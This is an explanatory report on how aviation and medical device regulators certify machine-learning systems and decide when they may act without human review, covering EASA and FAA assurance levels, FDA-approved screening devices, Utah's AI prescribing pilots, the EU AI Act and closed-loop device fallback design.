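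After training, the applicant has to show how well the network performs on the independent data, how small disturbances affect it, and how much worse it might perform on new inputs than on its training examples. The applicant also has to show that moving the network from the training computers to the aircraft's smaller ones hasn't degraded it. Engineers call this sequence W-shaped because it adds a second V to the traditional V-shaped diagram, in which design runs down one side and testing runs up the other.

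An accuracy threshold can be one of the requirements for certification, because the developer must show that the network meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. But the measured accuracy holds only inside the operational domain, and the system needs some way of detecting when it has left that domain.

The measured error rate also applies only to one frozen version of the network. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it does not permit certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain them on the ground and introduce updates through a controlled process. Updating a system every week, like consumer software, would keep invalidating the evidence for its approval.

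The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that would give manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic one process to follow. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These two statements are consistent if "correct" means that the network meets its performance requirement, even though it will get some individual cases wrong. Deciding which wrong answers the aircraft can tolerate still requires a safety assessment of the whole system.

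The FAA worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects makers to set requirements for characteristics such as the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. Makers would then have to prove that the deployed system meets them.

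The FAA has a point, since a careful process can still produce a poor network. But measurement can directly confirm only the higher failure rates in the testing table. For lower rates, a regulator depends on the process and on the system around the network, whichever approach it prefers.

After its first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

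### How much a learned function may do

Aviation software has a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The levels are A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety.

EASA's initial policy excludes learned components from items at levels A and B, and the first edition of the joint standard stops at level C. The standard's committee gives the novelty of the technology as the reason. Level C is also about the highest level at which testing is feasible. It would take 100 aircraft four months of continuous flying, which is expensive but conceivable, while level B would take them 34 years.

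The level depends on what the function is used for, not on its accuracy. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw apply the draft rules to a learned system that recognises which devices are plugged into an aircraft's computers. This task is level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting, so the same network with the same error rate could be acceptable for cabin lighting but unacceptable for emergency lighting.

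These limits exclude fewer applications than one might expect. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and classed only three of the applications as hazardous. Many involved tasks such as predicting when parts will need maintenance. However, they also found a cluster of computer vision applications that were both complex and critical, and these are the ones that could replace a pilot's eyesight.

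EASA also classifies systems by how they share work with people. The table follows EASA (2026), a paper the agency prepared for a conference of aviation regulators.

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
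| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A machine that decides every case above a confidence cutoff, with nobody watching those cases, looks like level 3. EASA's guidance first covered that level in a June draft (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The formal rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, which AIN expected in 2026, is supposed to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA still described the first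 as a proposal in its September 2026 conference paper.

EASA's approach relies heavily on human oversight, but the conference paper warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The first edition of the joint standard leaves out human factors, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. A manufacturer could therefore fully comply with the standard without knowing whether pilots catch the network's mistakes.

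### An adviser for cruising altitude

The FAA has no general rules for learned functions yet. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with narrow, less critical uses and learning from real projects. Applicants and the FAA agree on the evidence for each project in a document called an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins did this for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced the usual calculation, which takes a lot of computing power, with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and a wrong one should have at most a minor effect, so the function is level D.

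Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how this kind of evidence could show compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The network had to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system.

The paper doesn't give the network's error rate, so outsiders can't tell how accurate it had to be. As a rough estimate, under the illustrative limit of 10⁻³ per hour for minor failures, a function that made six recommendations an hour would need an accuracy of about 99.98% if every wrong one counted as a failure. The real requirement could be looser, since recommending an altitude that wastes a little fuel isn't a safety failure.

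The project shows that the FAA can fit a learned function into its existing process, but it was about as easy a case as possible. A conventional calculation exists, so Collins could presumably compute the right answer for as many test cases as it wanted. Someone training a network to find obstacles in camera images has no such calculation, and has to find and label the difficult images first.

### A simple monitor around a complicated function

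A more ambitious design lets the learned function control the aircraft, with a much simpler system that can stop it. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, describe the version in an industry standard, ASTM F3269. A safety monitor checks the complicated system's performance and commands. If the monitor detects a problem, it takes control and switches to a simpler, more predictable mode.

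The monitor only has to check whether the proposed action is dangerous, not find the best one. For example, if a network plans efficient routes through mountains, a monitor with a terrain map and an altimeter can check whether each route stays high enough and command a climb if it doesn't. Engineers can write requirements for that check and test it as ordinary software. The network can then propose poor routes fairly often, as long as the monitor catches the dangerous ones while the aircraft still has room to climb.

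A simple monitor works less well when it would have to detect what the network detects. In an example from Rivera and Dietrich, a vision system can't confirm that an unprepared landing site is safe, so a backup uses navigation aids to land at a known helipad or runway. This works if the vision system signals that it has failed. But if it overlooks a cable and reports that the site is clear, a monitor that checks only speed and height will allow the landing. Catching that error requires a second way of detecting cables, which makes the monitor more complex.

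Adding a runtime monitor doesn't automatically relax the standard for the network it monitors. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA allows no reduction in rigour merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. They list runtime monitors among the methods being explored for showing compliance.

### Safe enough, or safer than a pilot?

Rivera and Dietrich question the standard used to judge automation. They favour an approach, developed at the standards body ASTM, that would compare the automation of each task with the available human. It could accept an imperfect system if it made flying safer overall. They argue that pilots are unreliable backups and often cause the problem, and that certifying every autonomous system to the highest level would make the aircraft too expensive to build.

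Suppose, for illustration, that pilots doing a certain task cause one catastrophe per million hours and a machine would cause one per ten million. Over the fleet's 90 million hours, the pilots would have 90 accidents and the machine 9. The machine would fail the absolute limit because its catastrophe rate is 100 times the allowed 10⁻⁹ per hour. Keeping the pilots would result in 81 more accidents. They face no numerical limit because the FAA assigns no probability to crew error.

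The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other civil aviation system. EASA likewise says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", though it accepts that some applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods couldn't.

The comparison calls for caution, partly because pilots vary widely, which, as Rivera and Dietrich concede, makes it hard to say how good the machine must be. A machine that beats the average pilot may not make an airliner safer, because airliners already have two trained pilots who check each other and are helped by automation. An overall average can also hide new dangers. The machine's 9 accidents might all be ones that any pilot would have avoided, and a limit on each failure condition forces the maker to deal with those separately. Any design flaw in the machine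 would also be present in every aircraft in the fleet.

Rivera and Dietrich reply that a machine, once corrected, won't repeat the mistake. That is an advantage over training thousands of pilots, but they acknowledge that recertifying software can take years. In the meantime, the airline has to ground the fleet, restrict it or keep flying with the flaw.

The comparison is most persuasive where the human alternative is poor. If the only pilot of a light aircraft has collapsed, an automatic landing system that succeeds 95% of the time is far better than passengers who can't fly. The comparison is much less persuasive as an argument for removing a pilot from a crew that already does the job well.

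A comparative standard would also be easier to test against. To show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical machine is better than the pilots, its maker would need three million flight hours without a catastrophe, which 100 aircraft flying continuously would complete in a little over three years. If pilots were on board to step in during the trial, the maker would have to count every accident they prevented as a failure of the machine.

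## When do medical device regulators let a machine decide without a clinician?

Medical device regulators are more willing than aviation regulators to compare an imperfect machine with what people would get without it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for its maker's stated use. Each product has its own performance goals, which depend on the disease, the patients and what happens after a mistake, rather than an accuracy figure that every machine has to reach.

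Regulators have let some machines decide cases alone since 1998. In three approvals, for cervical slides, diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays, the machine's result is final only when it finds nothing wrong. If it finds something, a person also reviews the case. That person can correct a false alarm, though the review takes time. A missed disease can go unnoticed until the next test or until the patient falls ill.

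### Cervical slides

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for cancer and its early signs. NeoPath wanted its AutoPap machine to release some slides without anyone examining them. An FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, as Citeline's *In Brief* reported, and AutoPap could only recheck slides that technicians had already called negative. NeoPath then submitted more data. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*, and the FDA approved the new use that May.

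Under the terms in BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA's record, AutoPap identifies up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully as needing no further review. It also selects at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated as high risk.

In a batch of 10,000 successfully processed slides, staff could skip up to 2,500. They would examine at least 7,500 once and at least 1,500 of those again, for a total of at least 9,000 examinations. The saving may therefore be well below 25%, depending on how many second checks the laboratory did before.

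The 25% is a cap on coverage, and the terms include no accuracy figure for the released slides. The exclusion of high-risk slides doesn't depend on the machine's score, so it protects those women even from mistakes the machine would make with high confidence.

NeoPath compared its machine with existing practice in a study of more than 25,000 patient slides from five laboratories. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms with the machine. The study is stronger evidence than a simulation that reuses old human decisions because it was prospective and tested the machine in its intended use.

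Slide screening can be automated while leaving every decision to people. The FDA describes the ThinPrep Imaging System as helping the person screening a slide by picking out the parts of diagnostic interest.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and timely treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which tests for this damage (diabetic retinopathy) in a primary care clinic with no eye specialist present.

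A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Software on a remote server checks their quality and prompts staff to retake them if they are too poor. If the software then detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if it doesn't, she should be tested again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs still aren't good enough, the clinic has to retest her immediately or refer her.

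Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes the trial. The maker enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, and a specialist reading centre graded these without knowing the machine's results. The table covers the 857 people whose images the centre could grade.

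| Machine's result | People with more than mild retinopathy | People without it | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | Refer to an eye specialist |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | Test again in 12 months |
| Photographs not good enough | 10 | 28 | Retest immediately or refer |

Among the people who got a result, the machine found 173 of 198 ill people, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of 621 healthy ones, a specificity of 89.5%. The maker had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure there were enough ill participants. After correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The goals, fixed in advance, were 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

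The specificity is comfortably above its goal, but the sensitivity is only narrowly above its own. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. Another 35 people completed the trial without a usable grade from the reading centre. Under the extreme assumption that all of them were ill, the sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The machine's deferrals are the 38 people without a result. Ten of them (26%) were ill, almost the same share as among everyone else. The machine deferred people with poor photographs, who were not necessarily the people it would have misjudged, and it missed 25 ill people among those it did decide. If staff refer all 38, the machine and clinic together find 183 of the 208 ill people, or 88%. If nobody follows up the 38, the figure is 83%, which is below the goal.

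### Why missing one in eight was acceptable

Missing 25 of 198 ill people would be intolerable in some jobs, but the FDA accepted that rate here because retinopathy progresses slowly. A patient whom the machine misses should get another test, and the eye specialist she should be seeing every year anyway may find the damage. A false alarm leads only to an eye examination that doctors already recommend for everyone with diabetes.

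This gives the device credit for human action without estimating how often people respond. Another argument for the device is that it reaches patients who aren't getting their eyes checked, but those patients are probably the least likely to have a missed case caught at an annual eye examination.

Repeating the test is also a limited safeguard, because a patient whom the machine misses today would probably get the same wrong answer tomorrow. In a separate study, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. If each test independently missed 12.6% of ill people, two in a row would miss only 1.6%, but this consistency suggests that the true figure is higher.

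A test a year later helps mainly because the damage may be more obvious by then. The trial partly supports this, because the machine flagged every participant whose retinopathy had reached level 43 or higher on the standard severity scale. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, which can also threaten sight. It flagged 28 of the 29 people whose photographs showed significant swelling, and 16 of the 19 in whom a more sensitive scan showed it.

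### A goal for each product

The FDA's rules for this type of device set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The maker must measure both under the expected conditions of use and report confidence intervals. It must also test how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, provide training, and put the performance figures on the label.

Rival devices went through their own trials, including AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists its goals as sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%. Both AEYE-DS and IDx-DR look for the same disease in the same kind of patient, but their goals differ enough that a machine with 86% sensitivity and 84% specificity would meet only the IDx-DR goals, while one with 83% sensitivity and 88% specificity would meet only the AEYE-DS goals.

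The goals for IDx-DR partly reflected how many people the maker expected to enrol, because a small trial can't distinguish a sensitivity of 87% from one of 85%. Such goals therefore aren't purely a medical judgment about how many missed cases patients can tolerate.

### Normal chest X-rays

In Europe, the maker of a device like IDx-DR declares that the product conforms to EU law, and for all but the lowest-risk devices an independent certifier called a notified body checks the evidence. No central agency approves the device. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, got its certificate in March 2022 as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. It writes the final report on chest X-rays that show no abnormality, "without any involvement from a radiologist", according to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. Radiologists read all the others.

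Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* objects that this is partial autonomy at most, though still a significant step. It also describes some confusion about the approval, because Oxipit first published its quality management system certificate instead of the product's declaration. Hardian Health's author later saw the declaration and found it correct.

The most publicised test used 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. So the software clears a little over a third of the normal X-rays and almost none of the abnormal ones.

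Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 films are normal. At those rates, ChestLink would clear 2,912 normal films and 4 abnormal ones, and radiologists would read the other 7,084. The accepted-case error, the share of cleared films that are abnormal, would be about 0.14%. But if every film sent to a radiologist is counted as "abnormal", the software's accuracy is only 49%, so it would fail a fixed accuracy threshold even though it makes very few dangerous mistakes.

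Whether the four missed films matter depends on what they show. "Critical" presumably covers findings that need prompt action, such as a collapsed lung. A small shadow that turns out to be an early cancer might not count as critical at the time, yet it could matter more to the patient than many findings that do. Independent tests would also be useful because the figures come from the maker's press release.

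Coverage depends on how sick the patients are. Oxipit's chief executive said in Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* that the software would report about 30% of cases on average, which fits the example above. Hospital patients are sicker. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK comparison of 82,761 chest X-ray reports in which clinicians had called only 45% of the films normal. With the specificity from Oulu, ChestLink would clear about 16% of those films, roughly half the average that the chief executive gave.

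Partly for this reason, a hospital doesn't switch ChestLink straight to autonomous reporting. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes the steps. The software first analyses the hospital's old films to find out what share it could safely report. It then writes reports that Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check, and finally reports alone. A local audit like this can expose the kind of failure that the thyroid software had on images from a second source, but not very rare mistakes, unless the archive is large and someone has established the right answer for each film.

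### One radiologist or two

Bernstein and colleagues simulated breast screening in which no radiologist saw the low-scoring exams, and the simulated screening missed some cancers that radiologists had caught. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every exam, while software chose which exams needed a second reader and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

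Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the early results, screening with the software reduced screen-reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. If workload means the number of readings, only about one exam in eight can have had a second reader.

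Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have harmed the patient. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported this number in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

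| | Software-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that the software wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that limit. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large increase but does not show a decrease. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing Interval Cancers* (Hall, 2026) points to a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present that difference as descriptive only.

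The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the software's benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The software group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. The difference may include slow-growing cancers that a later round would have found and cancers that would never have caused harm, and detecting either kind raises sensitivity.

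MASAI is good evidence for using a score to decide how much human attention an exam gets, but much weaker evidence for using it to exclude an exam from human review entirely. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting exams by score, because the radiologists in the software group also had help with detection.

### Advice that a clinician can check

Much medical software only advises, and in the United States some of it needs no FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify as exempt decision support, a product has to meet four criteria, three of which Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* quotes from the law. In simpler words, the software

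- does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments;
- displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment; and
- enables her to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, no matter how well it explains its results. If it also clears patients on its own, it fails the last criterion as well. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind the suggestion could meet all four.

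The FDA revised its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Its earlier guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. The new guidance considers time pressure under the fourth instead, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach stays the same, and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

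The move makes sense, since takeover time matters for advice as well as for autopilots. But the criterion concerns what a clinician can review, and she may not review it. In the respiratory-failure experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could check the model's scores against each patient's records, but wrong scores still led them to make worse treatment decisions.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so an app that deals directly with patients doesn't obviously qualify. Covington notes that the new guidance doesn't address such apps.

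### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

Utah has gone further and is testing apps that may eventually prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend specific state rules for a company while it tests a product. In January 2026 the office reached an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers 191 common drugs, but the software may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

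A patient names the drug she needs, and the software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. Cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information go to a doctor. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out how review of the remaining cases would shrink:

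| Phase | What a clinician reviews |
|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Renewals soon after the software has issued them |
| Three | A random sample |

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. Healthesystems says it covers the first 250 patients, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, gives 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. Even if 250 patients in a row got correct renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same calculation that requires 299 cases to support a claim of 1%. A count for each class would show whether the software handles blood-pressure pills well and antidepressants badly.

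Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results Doctronic has published for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician disagreed, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

The 97% is the more flattering figure, partly because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software. Her opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and may have given the software's recommendations too much weight. The state has begun an independent review.

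For every 1,000 requests, these rates imply about 720 recommended renewals. A first physician would have held back about 65 of them, and both physicians would have held back about 22. Without review, those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. The harm might have been small, because many of the objections were requests for more information. In an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* classed the disagreements reported so far as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. It recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

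The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would lower the confidence cutoff or its rule-based equivalent, and the 91% figure wouldn't necessarily apply to the added cases, because they fall below the current cutoff.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it about the agreement too late and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That adequately defends the first phase, but the board was worried about what would follow. The state later dropped two drugs from the list. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician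 still had to approve every renewal in October, although the agreement was for 12 months. So far, the pilot has therefore measured the software's agreement with doctors but not how it performs without them.

### A threshold for removing review

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. In one, an app from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The patient photographs her face, and the app scores how severe her acne is and picks a treatment from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions without prior review, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

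Utah's pilot of Nolla's app comes close to a fixed accuracy threshold with human fallback. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance to the next phase only if the app and the reviewing physicians agree on at least 95% of prescriptions and the app has missed no "hard stops". These are cases where the patient should not get the drug and the app must immediately refer her to a physician.

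A separate rule for hard stops is sensible, because an average agreement rate counts a dangerous prescription the same as a harmless disagreement about a cream. But 100 patients are too few to test either rule properly. An app with a true agreement rate of only 90% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time. If ten of the 100 patients had a reason not to get the drug and the app caught all ten, its true rate of missed hard stops could still be as high as 26%.

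Whether software meets an accuracy threshold also depends on how disagreement between physicians is counted. Doctronic's software would miss a 95% requirement if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%), but would meet it if either physician's approval were enough (97%).

Monthly spot checks measure the app's accuracy but do little to protect individual patients. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A physician who checks a random 100 will find one error on average, and in about one month out of three she will find none. By the time she finds an error, the patient may have been using the cream for weeks. Patients can message a physician and pharmacists can question a prescription, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

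Letting a machine decide without a clinician may be acceptable for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are already sold without a prescription. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that AI practising medicine alone would have to meet very high standards, and that he doesn't think it can. Nolla at least met the licensing board before the pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

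The agreements suspend only Utah's own enforcement. Federal law still applies, including the FDA's authority over medical devices, and patients can still sue. Utah is also letting the machine make a different kind of decision from those approved for slides and scans. AutoPap, IDx-DR and ChestLink can wrongly clear a patient, but an app that prescribes can also give a patient a drug she should not take.

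### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds general duties to the existing rules for medical devices. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which would include ChestLink.

Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is.

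The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so it doesn't forbid autonomous reporting. But it is less clear what effective oversight means for a chest X-ray that no radiologist sees. ChestLink gives hospitals a daily summary of the cases it has reported alone, so someone can trace a decision afterwards. A radiologist who received the summary, however, could correct a missed tumour only if something led her to open that X-ray.

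Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no number. Makers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system resilient to errors and faults, for example with a backup. A maker could therefore comply with quite different sensitivities for retinopathy and breast cancer, as it can under the FDA's approach.

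Neither article binds medical device makers yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

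## What must a medical device do when it hands control back to a person?

The maker of a device that sedates a patient or controls her blood sugar has to decide in advance what the device will do after it detects a fault and before a person takes over. The drug already given keeps working during that time, and the patient may need more within minutes. A device that reads retinal photographs doesn't have this problem, because it can refer a difficult patient to a specialist and move on to the next one.

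The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (September 2023) describes what the agency wants in such devices. The guidance isn't binding, and for much of the engineering it refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing these controllers.

### The closed loop

An automated insulin system works in a repeating cycle:

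1. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose.
2. A controller, which is software, compares the estimate with a target and calculates a dose.
3. An actuator, in this case the pump, delivers the insulin.
4. The patient's glucose changes, and the sensor measures it again.

Similar loops can adjust an anaesthetic, the oxygen from a ventilator or a drug that raises blood pressure.

Under the standard, makers specify how quickly the loop reaches its target, how far it overshoots and how closely it then stays on target. These measures take the place of an accuracy figure, because a loop has no share of cases decided correctly. Suppose a doctor sets a target blood pressure of 75 for a patient whose pressure is 60. If the pressure climbs to 81 and then settles at 76, the device has overshot by 6 and has a lasting error of 1. Whether that is good enough depends on the patient and the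 drug.

The patient is the hardest part of the control loop to predict. Two people may respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response may change when she eats, moves or receives another drug. Trials can't cover every combination, so the FDA accepts computer models of patients as part of the evidence if the maker shows the models are credible.

The sensor may also measure only a substitute for what matters. In newborns, for example, continuous blood tests may not be possible, so a device may have to rely on a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. The FDA warns that a sensor can be accurate enough for use on its own but not for closed-loop control. A controller may act immediately on an implausible reading that a nurse could check first.

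The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks makers of learned controllers to describe the model, its training and its data, and to show that the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. Beyond that, it tells them to discuss their design and test plan with the FDA.

### From fault to takeover

When a medical device detects a fault and stops automatic control, it enters a fallback mode. In one of the FDA's examples, the sensor of a drug-delivery device becomes disconnected. The device alerts the clinician and continues to give the drug at a fixed, preset rate. It also shows why it changed modes, how much drug it has given, the patient's recent vital signs and how to solve the problem.

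Stopping the drug would be safer in some devices and dangerous in others, so no single fallback mode would suit them all. A sedated patient usually wakes up if the sedative stops, but a person with type 1 diabetes becomes seriously ill if she goes without insulin for long enough.

The guidance also covers the information that passes between device and person when automation starts or ends. Entrance criteria are the information the device must have about the patient and its own condition before it takes control. Exit criteria are the information it must give the user when an automated mode ends. If the clinician later restarts automation, the device should prompt her to enter any treatment she gave in the meantime. Suppose the limit is 100 mg of a drug per hour, the device has given 60 mg, and she has added 30 mg by hand. Without her entry, the device would calculate that it could give another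 40 mg, when the limit allows only 10 mg.

Users need to know how to switch out of an automated mode when the treatment looks wrong, and the fallback mode must not get in their way. Unlike the autopilot rule, the guidance doesn't prescribe a particular control for this, but it recommends that makers consider how long users take to react, whether they can reach the necessary settings, and how much training they need. Some tasks are too fast for this kind of fallback. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, which may be safer without real-time human control.

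A device can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a device controls her blood pressure. The device gives more and more of the drug, so her pressure looks normal and the pressure alarm stays silent. Once the pump reaches its maximum rate, her pressure falls, and the nurse has to deal with an emergency that has been developing for an hour. An autopilot that compensates for ice on the wings causes the same problem for pilots. The FDA recommends that a device display how much drug it is giving and has given, and warn users when it approaches its limits.

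All of this depends on the device detecting the fault. A disconnected sensor is easy to detect, but a sensor that has drifted may keep sending plausible numbers. The device then stays in automatic mode and treats the patient based on wrong readings. For some devices, the FDA therefore suggests monitoring the sensor's performance and switching to a backup sensor or a fallback mode if that performance deteriorates.

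### Four hazards for the user

Automation can also make its users worse at taking over. The FDA names four hazards, shown here with invented examples.

| Hazard | What happens to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | She monitors the device less often or less carefully | She doesn't notice that the drug rate has been rising for an hour |
| Automation bias | She believes the device without checking | She trusts a normal reading from a loose sensor |
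| Loss of situational awareness | She knows less about the patient or the device | An alarm sounds and she doesn't know how much drug the patient has had |
| Skill degradation | She gets out of practice | She can't remember how to adjust the dose by hand |

A better display can help with the third hazard by showing the recent history, but it won't restore a skill the user has lost.

If the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and intervene, the FDA recommends that the maker submit human factors tests showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Participants should receive the same training as real users. These tests are usually simulations, but some mistakes with automation appear only in real use, so makers may also need to test in a clinic. The agency also wants clinical studies to record how users respond when a device enters a fallback mode.

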